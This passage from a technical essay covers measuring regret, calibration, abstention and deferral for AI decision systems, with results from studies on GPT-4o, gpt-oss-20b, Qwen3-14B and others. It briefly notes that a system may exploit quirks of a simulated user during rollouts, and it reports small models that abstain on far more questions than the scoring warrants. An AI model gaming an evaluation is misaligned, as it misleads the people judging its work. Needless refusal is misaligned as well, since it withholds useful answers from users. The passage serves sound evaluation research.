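At a probability of 0.970, opening the door has a good expected payoff, but listening again has a better one, so opening is a small error with a regret of about 0.5. Opening after a single report has a regret of 11.5.

The value of information depends on how long it will be useful. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) studies a gambler who chooses repeatedly between two coins without knowing which is better. In one example, the first coin wins either 55 or 45 percent of the time and the second either 70 or 30 percent, so tossing the second reveals more. The optimal gambler sometimes picks the second coin even when the first has better odds on current evidence, and does so more often in longer games. A test that scores each toss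 separately would count these choices as errors.

### A language model in front of two doors

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) gives results from September 2026 for GPT-4o playing the Tiger problem with the payoffs above. The model played the same 40 games in each of three versions, and every game began with one free report. In the first version, the model saw only the latest report. In the second, it kept a written summary of its beliefs. In the third, a separate program applied Bayes' rule to all the reports and gave the model the exact probability for each door, but no threshold.

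| What the model received | Correct door | Average listens | Mean return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 | −12.00 | −25.75 to 1.75 |
| Its own written summary | 32 of 40 (80%) | 0 | −12.00 | −25.75 to 1.75 |
| Exact probability | 38 of 40 (95%) | 1.45 | 3.06 | −4.41 to 8.24 |

The model opened a door on the first turn of every game when it wasn't given the exact probability. When it was, it usually listened first, but less than it should have. An optimal player would listen about 3.2 more times after the free report, find the right door in 99.5 percent of games and earn about 5.0 on average.

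Success rates don't show how badly the first two versions perform. A player who is right 80 percent of the time scores −12, only slightly better than the score of about −12.8 from listening for all 20 turns and never opening a door.

The samples are small. Opening the wrong door instead of the right one lowers a game's return by 110, so a single game moves a 40-game average by 2.75, and the numbers of successful games differ by only six. The interval for the exact-probability version includes zero by Chattopadhayay and Halder's own figures, although they write that it is the only one that excludes zero. They ran the same version for another 25 games as a baseline for other tests, and it found the right door in 84 percent of them, with a mean return of −9.23. The average return across both runs is about −1.7.

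Their larger test was a simulated attack on a network of six machines, where the attacker doesn't know which are vulnerable. The mean return was −2.80 with exact probabilities, −5.40 with only the latest observation and 7.87 with the written summary, but the intervals overlapped too much to rank the three. The researchers had planned to include a model that reasons step by step and two conventional planning programs, but did not have the budget. It is therefore possible that GPT-4o would have listened more if asked to reason first. The Tiger games support only the narrower claim that this model can fail to gather information, even at a small penalty, when its prompt gives no indication of how uncertain it is.

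### Inconsistency and missing information

After the first report, an optimal player would earn 5.0, while someone who knows where the tiger is would earn 10. Hirling and colleagues measure regret against a fully informed player, so even the best policy in their study usually has some regret. The running example instead measures regret against someone who has the same information as the player. An evaluator has to say which standard a regret figure uses.

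The two standards differ by the value of the missing information. When no dry run is available, executing a group C request has an average cost of 1.14. Of that, 0.2 is regret as the running example defines it, and the other 0.94 is the value of knowing whether the request is harmful.

Okcu and colleagues made this split in their October 2026 study of language model agents in grid worlds. Their formula is

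local regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The *belief–action gap* is the expected value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its estimated belief. One study analysed 3,194 decisions by the open model gpt-oss-20b in a task where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs with *probes*, small classifiers that read its position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. They compared the moves the model made when forced to answer immediately with those it made after reasoning.

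| Quantity | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

The last two columns cover 762 decisions in states that the probes had not seen in training. On these decisions, total regret hardly changed, but the gap fell by more than a third while the value of the missing information rose. Looking only at the total would therefore suggest that reasoning made little difference.

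The rise in missing information is doubtful because the model could see the whole grid at every step. The estimate depends on how well the probes could read the model's position, and their accuracy fell from 34.8 percent before reasoning to 13.1 percent afterwards. The position may simply have been harder to read from the last few words of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues warn that probes show what can be decoded, not what the model believes.

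The values are also estimates, obtained by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the values that best explain an agent's choices. On states left out of the fitting, these values predicted 29.2 percent of the moves made before reasoning and 45.2 percent of those made afterwards. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25 percent. The two sets of values were fitted separately, so they may not be fully comparable in scale, although the direction of the results held when one setting of the method was varied.

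A more basic limit is that values fitted to an agent's choices describe what it seems to prefer. An agent that consistently walks away from the goal would appear to prefer that, and its belief–action gap would be small. The lemma requires the true optimal values, which a planner can calculate in this grid by finding the shortest route from every state. The fit was much better when the researchers used the planner's moves instead of the agent's. In a related experiment with four rooms, accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 percent. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about good moves that it often didn't act on. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

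### Ways to estimate long-run regret

The evaluator can estimate regret most directly, without the lemma, by running the system and the reference policy many times on the same job and subtracting the average totals. This gives regret relative to the reference, but it doesn't show which decisions caused it. To find those, the evaluator needs *V* and *Q*.

**Exact solution.** For a small problem with known rules, a computer can find the best action in each situation by working backwards from the last step, using the values of the situations that could follow. A related method, *value iteration*, repeats this kind of calculation until the values stop changing. The Tiger table above comes from a calculation of this kind.

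Hidden facts quickly make the method impractical, because the situation then includes a probability for every combination of them. Six machines that may or may not be vulnerable have 64 combinations, and 20 machines have more than a million. Approximations can misjudge the value of information. QMDP, for example, assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. In the Tiger problem, it gives listening a value of 8.5 after one report, when the true value is 5.0. It would give the same value to waiting a turn without listening, if waiting also had a reward of -1.

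An exact solution also depends on an accurate model of the world. If the sensor is right 70 percent of the time instead of 85, a lead of three reports gives a probability of 0.927 that a door is safe, not 0.995, and the player should keep listening. A reference policy calculated with the 85 percent figure would open the door, and a system that made the same mistake would appear to have no regret.

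A *rollout* plays a job forward from a chosen situation. The evaluator saves a situation that the system reached, tries each available action from there several times, continues each run to the end and compares the actions' average total payoffs. Kakade and Langford estimate action values this way and show that the number of rollouts needed grows with the square of the ratio of the payoff range to the allowed error.

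Large losses therefore take few rollouts to detect. In the running example, ten rollouts of each action are enough to detect the regret of 18 from executing a group E request. Measuring the regret of 0.2 in group C with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 2,000 rollouts of each action. Rare disasters are the exception. If an action causes a disaster in 1 of every 1,000 runs, 100 rollouts will miss it 90 percent of the time.

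Measured regret also depends on which policy finishes the run. The lemma requires optimal play after the branch. If the system itself continues, its later errors count towards the loss from the earlier action, and adding up such losses would count the damage from an unrepaired error many times. A weak policy can also make every action look equally bad. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 positions where random moves would take about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. Rollouts that continued at random would almost never reach it, so they would show no difference between a step towards the goal and a step away from it.

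Finally, rollouts need a way to restore a situation. An evaluator can restore a disk or a database from a copy, but can't return a user to the state they were in before reading an email. A simulated user can replace the real one, but the system may exploit some quirk of the simulation.

An evaluator can train a value function on past runs to predict the final total from a situation and an action, then subtract its predictions for different actions to estimate the regret at each step. This takes little enough compute to apply to every step of every run. But the errors in the two predictions can add up, so if each prediction can be wrong by *e*, the total regret over 100 steps can be wrong by 200*e*. If *e* is 0.1, the errors could produce a false regret of 20 or hide a real one.

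The errors are also likely to be largest in the situations where they matter most, those that follow an unrepaired error. A model trained on the reference's runs has no examples of these situations and may give them the high values of the orderly situations they resemble. A model trained on the system's own runs has such examples, but it learns the totals that this system achieves rather than the totals that optimal play would achieve.

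Learned values are therefore better for choosing which steps to examine than for producing the final figure. An evaluator can use them to find the steps with the largest apparent losses, then run rollouts from those steps. The evaluator should also run rollouts from some steps chosen at random from the system's own runs, because selecting by learned values can miss steps where the value function underestimates the loss.

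## Calibration curves and the quality of abstention

An evaluator who knows the outcome of each case can test a system's probabilities by comparing them with observed frequencies, without knowing the true probabilities. This test is especially useful for systems that may decline to answer, since they do so when their stated confidence falls below a threshold.

### Building and reading the curve

To draw a *calibration curve*, the evaluator groups the cases by reported probability into *bins*, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The evaluator then plots each bin as a point, with the average reported probability on the horizontal axis and the share of cases in which the event happened on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The system underestimates the risk where points lie above the diagonal and overestimates it where they lie below.

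To see where the system acts wrongly, the evaluator can draw a vertical and a horizontal line at the threshold, dividing the plot into four parts. In the upper left, the system takes no precaution although the event is common enough to justify one. In the lower right, it takes a needless precaution. Bins in the other two parts lead to the right action for the bin as a whole, however far they lie from the diagonal, so distance from the diagonal doesn't show whether the system acts wrongly.

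The assistant that reports half the true probability has five points, all above the diagonal, but only group C's point, at a reported 0.03 and an observed 0.06, is in the upper left. System 2 reports 0.005 for every request in groups A, D and E, and the observed frequency in that bin is 0.044. This is almost nine times the reported risk but still below the threshold of 0.05, so the plot shows no wrong decision. System 2's regret of 540 does not show up in the plot because the bin averages 700 routine requests with the 50 most dangerous ones.

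### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of the curve is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed frequency − average reported probability|

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. System 1, which swaps the probabilities of groups B and C, has an ECE of 0.005 when each reported probability has its own bin. With ten bins of equal width, groups A, B and C all fall into the lowest bin, the two errors largely cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.001.

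Very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because they hold so few cases that chance alone moves the observed frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated system is right 80 percent of the time, chance produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.10 in bins of ten cases and about 0.03 in bins of a hundred. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoothed version that avoids the choice of bins but keeps the measure's other faults.

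One of those faults is that a system can get a perfect ECE by always reporting the overall rate, like the assistant that reports 0.045 for every request. Subramani and colleagues give an example of the reverse, a confidence estimator that assigns 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.25, but it makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5.

### When to abstain

For a system that answers questions, the event is that its answer is wrong, and abstaining is the protective action. Research on abstention usually quotes the opposite probability, the system's *confidence* that its answer is right. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*). If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected score for giving it is

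*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive when the system's confidence *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below, so the system should answer when *p* is at least *t*. This is the familiar decision threshold in another form. A wrong answer has a loss of *t* / (1 − *t*) and a needless abstention has a loss of 1, so the threshold for the probability of error is 1 − *t*.

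The rule of abstaining below a confidence threshold goes back to Chow, who showed in 1970 that it minimizes risk when abstaining carries a fixed penalty (Ortiz, 2026, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*). Most language model benchmarks have no such threshold. They score both wrong answers and abstentions as 0, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

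In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose adding a *confidence target* to each question's instructions, stating the value of *t* and the penalty for an error. They suggest targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, for which the formula *t*/(1 − *t*) gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the paper prints 2 for the middle one, which would match a target of 2/3). They want the penalty stated because students, too, would object to an unspecified one. They also want these targets in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which marks software patches right or wrong, and not only in specialised hallucination tests.

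Researchers write the same rule with different payoffs. Some give 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, while others give 1, 0 and *t*. Both lead to the same decisions, but their total scores are not comparable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a training method, TruthRL, that always uses a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a target of 0.5.

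### Two systems with the same answers

Suppose Systems X and Y give identical answers to 1,000 questions and get 800 right. The target is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points.

System X reports a confidence of 0.8 for every question. It is perfectly calibrated, and 0.8 is above the target, so it answers every question and scores 800 − 3 × 200 = 200.

System Y reports a probability of 0.70 on 600 questions and gets 95 percent of them right. It reports 0.60 on the other 400 and gets 57.5 percent right. Both reported probabilities are below the target, so it abstains on every question and scores 0. If the owner replaces them with the observed frequencies, 0.95 and 0.575, System Y answers the 600 questions, still abstains on the other 400, and scores 570 − 3 × 30 = 480.

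Recalibration can't help System X, because its reports don't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. How well a system ranks questions therefore limits what abstention can achieve, and whether a fixed rule reaches that limit depends only on calibration at the threshold. If the target were 0.65, System Y would answer the right 600 questions without recalibration, even though its reported 0.70 would still be just as far from 0.95.

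### Risk and coverage

*Coverage* is the share of cases a system decides, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those cases. To draw a *risk–coverage curve*, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate for the top 1 percent, the top 2 percent and so on. If confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the curve stays low at first and climbs towards the overall error rate.

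System Y's risk is 5 percent up to 60 percent coverage, then rises to 20 percent when it answers every question. System X has no basis for choosing between questions, so its risk is 20 percent at every coverage. Recalibration changes neither curve, because a risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) use it in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* to measure the ranking directly, which ECE doesn't do.

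A model with fewer errors gets a smaller AURC even if its confidences are useless, so some researchers subtract the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have. AURC also depends heavily on the most confident answers, because the risk at low coverage is calculated from very few answers. With 1,000 answers, an error in the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to the area as an error in the 500th.

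*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes AUGRC, a correction that Traub and colleagues introduced in 2024. AUGRC multiplies the error rate among answered cases by coverage before averaging, so the vertical axis shows the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. With 1,000 cases, an error in the most confident answer then counts about twice as much as an error in the 500th most confident.

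| Measure | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.085 |
| Corrected area, AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Score at a target of 0.75 | 200 | 0 |
| Score after recalibration | 200 | 480 |

ECE favours System X and the three ranking measures favour System Y, but neither kind of measure predicts both scores. The areas also average over coverages that an owner with a fixed target would never use. Vickers and others raised the same objection to the Brier score.

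Selective risk usually counts all errors equally. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines it for any loss and presents a system for checking scientific claims, designed on the assumption that endorsing a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one. The paper still evaluates the system with the plain error rate, so its reported risks count both errors equally.

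### What recalibration can repair

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides regret into two parts, using the same distinction that separates Systems X and Y. *Calibration regret* is the part that disappears if the owner replaces each reported probability with the outcome frequency observed at that probability. *Grouping regret* is the part that remains because cases with different true probabilities share one reported probability.

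Let *c* be the observed frequency among cases with a given report. Then, for each of those cases,

calibration regret = (*M* + *F*) × |*c* − *t*| if the report and *c* lie on opposite sides of the threshold *t*, and 0 if they don't

This is the earlier formula for the cost of a disagreement, with *c* in place of the true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that applying the ordinary threshold to *c* is the best decision rule possible with the reported probabilities alone.

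System Y's regret is all of the first kind. *M* + *F* is 4 at a target of 0.75, so abstaining on the 600 easy questions loses 4 × 0.20 × 600 = 480. System X's is all of the second kind, if nothing distinguishes the questions within Y's two groups. Answering the 400 hard questions loses 4 × 0.175 × 400 = 280, and no recalibration can recover it. The assistants in the running example divide just as sharply:

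| Assistant | ECE | Calibration regret | Grouping regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports half the true probability | 0.0225 | 20 | 0 |
| System 1 | 0.0050 | 50 | 0 |
| System 2 | 0.0293 | 0 | 540 |
| Reports 0.045 for every request | 0 | 0 | 560 |

The assistant with a perfect ECE has the largest regret, and recalibration would do nothing for either of the two most dangerous systems.

System 1 is unusual because its calibration curve decreases between reported probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06. Moving the cutoff, as in the threshold sweep, reduces its regret from 50 to 20. Replacing each reported probability with its observed frequency removes all of the regret, because it also reverses the order of groups B and C. The two repairs are equivalent if the curve never decreases.

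Calibration regret is easy to estimate from the curve. Grouping regret is harder, because it depends on how the true probabilities vary among cases with the same report. If *v* is the variance of those probabilities, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that, per case,

grouping regret ≤ ½ × (*M* + *F*) × (√(*v* + (*c* − *t*)²) − |*c* − *t*|)

They also derive a lower bound. For the 750 requests to which System 2 assigns 0.005, *v* is about 0.023, and the two bounds put the total grouping regret between about 350 and 1,100. The actual figure is 540. Even the lower end of the range exceeds the reference policy's cost of 295. For a given variance, grouping regret can be largest where *c* is close to the threshold, as it is here.

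To estimate *v* in practice, the evaluator has to split cases with the same report by other features, such as the type of request, and compare the frequencies between groups. This detects only differences that those features capture. If nobody thinks to separate a new kind of attack from routine work, the estimate will miss the difference between them.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested the split between calibration regret and grouping regret on hate-speech detection, with 6 pre-trained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Estimated calibration regret explained 88 percent of the variation in how much recalibration helped. ECE and similar measures explained very little of it, because they don't depend on the threshold. The sum of estimated calibration and grouping regret explained 83 percent of the variation in the gain from *fine-tuning*, which here meant retraining the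 model's last layer. On its own, the grouping estimate explained only about half of the variation in what fine-tuning and similar methods added beyond recalibration, though no other measure explained more than a tenth.

*Isotonic regression*, a simple method that fits a never-decreasing curve, led to the best decisions of any recalibration method and was at least ten times faster than the others. Further work on recalibration therefore yielded little improvement, and larger gains required methods that use more information about each case.

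### Does recalibration improve abstention?

Rabanser and Papernot reach a seemingly stronger conclusion, that this kind of recalibration hardly improves abstention. They measure the gap between a system's accuracy at each coverage and the accuracy of a perfect ranking. A *monotone* recalibration never reverses the order of two cases, so the same cases stay in the top 60 percent and the accuracy at 60 percent coverage can't change.

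They tested this with three kinds of neural network on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition benchmark with 100 categories. *Temperature scaling*, a common method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, improved ECE in every case but left the gap largely unchanged. It can reorder a few cases when there are more than two categories, so its effect on the gap isn't exactly zero. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changes which cases rank highest. They also warn against recalibrating with coarse bins, which gives many cases the same confidence and so destroys part of the ranking.

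The result doesn't conflict with System Y's gain from 0 to 480, because Rabanser and Papernot hold the coverage fixed, while a confidence target fixes the threshold and lets the coverage vary. A hospital whose clinicians can review exactly 40 percent of cases needs only a good ranking. An owner who sets a penalty for errors and lets the system decide how much to answer also needs calibrated confidences.

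### Language models that may decline

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows both repairs in Qwen3-14B, an open language model. The model answered short factual questions and was then asked whether each answer was true. Its confidence was calculated from the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". A filter showed the answer only if the confidence exceeded a target of 0.65 or 0.85.

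They compared the raw confidence, the same confidence after monotone recalibration on 500 questions, and a *selector*, a separately trained copy of the model that had learned from 8,000 marked answers to recognise wrong ones. A right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0. These are averages over the two targets, on 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA set and 500 from NQ-Open:

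| Test set | Confidence used | AUC | Coverage | Selective risk | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Raw | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| TriviaQA | Recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Raw | 0.648 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| NQ-Open | Recalibrated | 0.648 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Selector, recalibrated | 0.787 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

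On TriviaQA, recalibration turned a loss into a gain without changing how the answers were ranked. The selector then improved the ranking, which let the model answer more questions with fewer errors. Most of the extra coverage came at the stricter target, where the recalibrated filter had shown only two of 2,000 answers. Recalibrating the old confidence scores on the 8,000 marked answers made no difference, so the selector's gain came from new information about the answers.

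On NQ-Open, the selector again ranked answers much better, but all three methods scored below a system that always abstains. Terven and colleagues had recalibrated on TriviaQA questions and reused that calibration unchanged. At a target of 0.65, only 54 percent of the answers the selector accepted were right. If the confidences had been calibrated for the new questions, abstention should have scored at least zero on average, so poor calibration explains at least part of the failure.

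Grading errors also account for some of the selector's negative score on NQ-Open. A reviewer checked 150 responses and accepted 40 that the automatic grader had marked wrong because they didn't match a listed answer. After these corrections, the selector's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it was a loss. Its advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed.

In that study, software outside the model applied the target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tests whether models apply a target themselves when the prompt states it. The main experiment used 1,000 factual questions and 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

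Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent on half of those questions. However, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point with the instruction and lowered it slightly without it. A high abstention rate is therefore no evidence that a model is taking the penalty into account.

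The study includes a consistency test that doesn't require probabilities. A model whose beliefs stay the same should never decline a question at one target and answer it at a stricter one. On average, the models broke this rule on 13.5 percent of questions, and the worst did so on 40 percent. Some of these reversals could be noise, or the stated target might have changed the model's beliefs.

Another test supplied the missing estimate by telling the models how likely their answers were to be right. Their responses to the target barely improved, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target. Two of the four model families also relied considerably on their own assessment of the answer, so for them the test less clearly separates a failure to apply the target from other causes.

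An external threshold on recalibrated confidence scored higher than the "I abstain" line, at least at a target of 0.5. With the threshold, the models answered 46 percent of the questions and got 71 percent of those right. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7 percent but got 82 percent of those right. The line gives a lower selective risk but a much lower score, because the models decline hundreds of questions that are worth answering. The comparison somewhat favours the external threshold, since the recalibration used marked questions from the same sets. When the researcher recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, whose questions range from popular to obscure subjects, the external threshold scored lower than always abstaining at a target of 0.75.

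These small models may not be typical. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence predicted whether it would abstain on multiple-choice questions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or other features did. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the models rarely abstained, but their confidence still ranked answers usefully as the stated penalty rose. The larger models therefore seem to have a usable confidence signal, whether or not they act on it.

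A model's internal activity may provide a better ranking of its answers by reliability than the probabilities it gives them. Eusebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how this activity changes from layer to layer, and compared it with the probability the model gave its chosen answer. Across nine models and five multiple-choice tasks, the classifier lowered AURC in 41 of 45 combinations. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-3B on the MMLU knowledge test, from 0.505 to 0.287. Where the original ranking was already good, the gain was often less than a percentage point. The classifier was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, so its performance on unfamiliar material is an open question.

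A well-calibrated system may not become less confident when it has less evidence than usual. Ortiz gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, with up to 18 still frames from each. The ECE was 0.018, and raising the confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6 to 9.4 percent while coverage fell from 98.7 to 63.7 percent. With only six frames, the median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the confidence doesn't reflect how much evidence the model has, but the problem seems milder than that. At the higher threshold, the error rate with six frames was still about 9 percent, with coverage of 53.7 percent, so the model did become less confident on some of the questions where the missing frames mattered.

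### Who receives the deferred cases

Selective risk excludes the cases a system defers. A model that defers almost every patient, as some did in the medical tests described earlier, can have a very low selective risk while leaving all the hard decisions to someone else.

In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues argue that a model's value depends on the whole workflow. When customer-support software can't identify what a customer wants, passing the request to a person is a nuisance, but starting the wrong process is worse, and how much worse depends on the business. They add that people who choose a model by accuracy implicitly assume that a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention, which is rarely true.

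The usual score of 0 for abstaining treats it as the end of the matter. Suppose instead that a person receives the question, answers it correctly with probability *q*, and takes time worth *k* points. Errors cost the same whoever makes them. Answering then has a higher expected score than deferring when

*p* > *q* − *k* × (1 − *t*)

If the target is 0.75, handing a question to a person has a cost of 0.2, and that person is right 90 percent of the time, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.85. If the person would be right only 60 percent of the time, the system should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.55. The system's confidence therefore has to be compared with the person's reliability on the same question.

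In the running example, sending a request to a reviewer cost 0.4, on the assumption that the reviewer never errs. Suppose the reviewer in fact lets through 10 percent of harmful requests and stops 5 percent of harmless ones. The expected cost of deferring is then 0.4 plus the cost of those errors:

| Group | Probability of harm | Execute | Hold | Defer, perfect reviewer | Defer, fallible reviewer |
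|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.995 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.06 | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.50 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| E | 0.95 | 18.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.21 |

The assistant should defer groups B, C and D if the reviewer is perfect. With the fallible reviewer, it should hold group D itself, because 2 of the 20 harmful requests in that group would get past the reviewer. If the owner overlooks this and defers group D, the loss on its 40 requests is 55 instead of 20.

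The reviewer's average error rate may also be the wrong one to use, since deferred cases tend to be hard for people too. If the reviewer misses 40 percent of the harmful requests in groups B and C, the expected loss from deferring is about 0.75 and 0.90 per request, only slightly less than that of the assistant's own best action. The evaluator should therefore measure the reviewer's errors on the cases the system defers, at the volume it defers them, because a person who checks 250 requests a day may miss a larger share of the harmful ones than a person who checks 25.

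## Estimating regret from limited data and reporting it

The regrets in the running example are exact because the example gives every request's true probability of harm. A real evaluator rarely has those probabilities, and often sees only the outcome of the action taken. For example, if an assistant held a request, its records don't show what would have happened if it had executed the request.

### Where the missing facts can come from

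In a simulator, such as the one in the robot-push study, the evaluator can run the same situation many times and count the outcomes of each action. However, the simulated probabilities may differ from the real ones.

Experts can instead examine each request, whichever action the assistant took, and decide whether it would have been harmful. These *adjudicated labels* cover both actions, but each is a yes or no rather than a probability, so they can't show whether a single decision was wise. They are still enough to estimate total regret, because the system's total cost minus the reference policy's total cost on the same labelled requests equals, on average, the system's regret relative to that policy.

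Regret estimates are noisier when they use yes-or-no labels instead of known probabilities. With 300 randomly chosen requests, System 1's regret of 50 per 1,000 requests has a standard error of 5 if the probabilities are known. With labels for the same requests, the standard error is 123, because each harmful request in groups B and C moves the result by 20 points. Matching the simulator's precision would take about 180,000 labelled requests.

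Labels can also be wrong, and even a small error rate can distort the estimated cost when harm is rare. If the experts mislabel 1 percent of the harmless requests in group A as harmful, the apparent cost of executing that group's requests triples, from 66.5 to about 199.

Logged outcomes are cheap and real, but they reveal harm only in the requests that the assistant executed.

### What logs can settle

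Suppose the reference policy has handled 1,000 requests, executing groups A and B and holding the rest. The owner wants to know from the logs whether System 1, which would have held group B, would have done better. The logs contain the outcomes for group B, where 6 of the 150 requests were harmful, so holding the group would have cost 30 more than executing it.

But System 1 would have executed group C, for which the logs contain no outcomes. If *h* of those 100 requests were harmful, executing them all would have cost 19*h* and holding them cost 100 − *h*, so executing them would have changed the total by 20*h* − 100. Since *h* could be from 0 to 100, System 1's total could be from 70 lower to 1,930 higher than the reference policy's. System 2 differs from the reference policy only on groups D and E, which the reference policy held, so its total could be from 50 lower to 950 higher. The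 logs are therefore least informative about requests that the old policy held and a new system would execute.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) narrow such ranges in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* by removing the cases in which neither policy acts. System 1 and the reference policy both hold groups D and E. Nobody knows how many of those requests were harmless, but both policies incur the same loss on them, so the unknown number cancels when one policy's total is subtracted from the other's. Bounding each total separately before subtracting would give a wider range, from −120 to 1,980.

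The improvement is small here because holding has a low cost. It is larger where failing to act is the costly error, as in the health programme that Guerdan and colleagues used as an example. They compared past enrolment decisions, which physicians made with an algorithm's help, to those the algorithm alone would have made. The data were about 48,000 synthetic records that preserved the averages and correlations of real ones. When turning away a sick patient was ten times as costly as enrolling a healthy one, the narrower range lay entirely on one side of zero, which suggests that the algorithm alone would have had the higher expected cost. They don't treat this result as conclusive for either policy. In their simulations with small samples, the wider ranges contained the true difference more often than the narrower ones.

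Even the narrower ranges are often too wide to be useful without further assumptions. If experts can credibly say that between 2 and 15 percent of group C is harmful, System 1's range shrinks to from 30 lower to 230 higher. Comparing reviewers of different strictness can give similar limits if requests are assigned to them at random, because the lenient reviewers let through some requests that the strict ones would have held. The owner can also run a random sample of held requests in a copy of the system.

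If the range still includes zero, the owner has to decide anyway. Manski recommends combining such ranges with a criterion like minimax regret, which picks the action with the smallest maximum regret. Based on the logs alone, switching to System 1 could lose as much as 1,930, while keeping the reference policy could lose at most 70, so the owner should keep the reference policy.

### Tests that find no failures

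About 1 percent of requests belong to group E. A random test of 300 requests from a long stream contains three of them on average, but it has a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none.

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper 95 percent bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation works when *n* is more than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations with no complications.

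Three hundred trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate. Group E makes up 1 percent of requests, so the result is compatible with an assistant that executes every group E request, for a regret of 180 per 1,000 requests. If the evaluator instead tests 300 requests from group E and finds no failures, the upper bound is 1 percent of that group, and the regret from group E is at most 1.8 per 1,000 requests overall.

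Using the upper bound as an estimate of the rate can lead to poor decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such attempts to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose 50 requests of a new type are all harmless. The upper bound is 0.06, so an assistant that acted on it would hold every request of this type. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the estimate is now 1/52, or 0.019. At that probability, the expected loss from holding is more than two and a half times the expected loss from executing.

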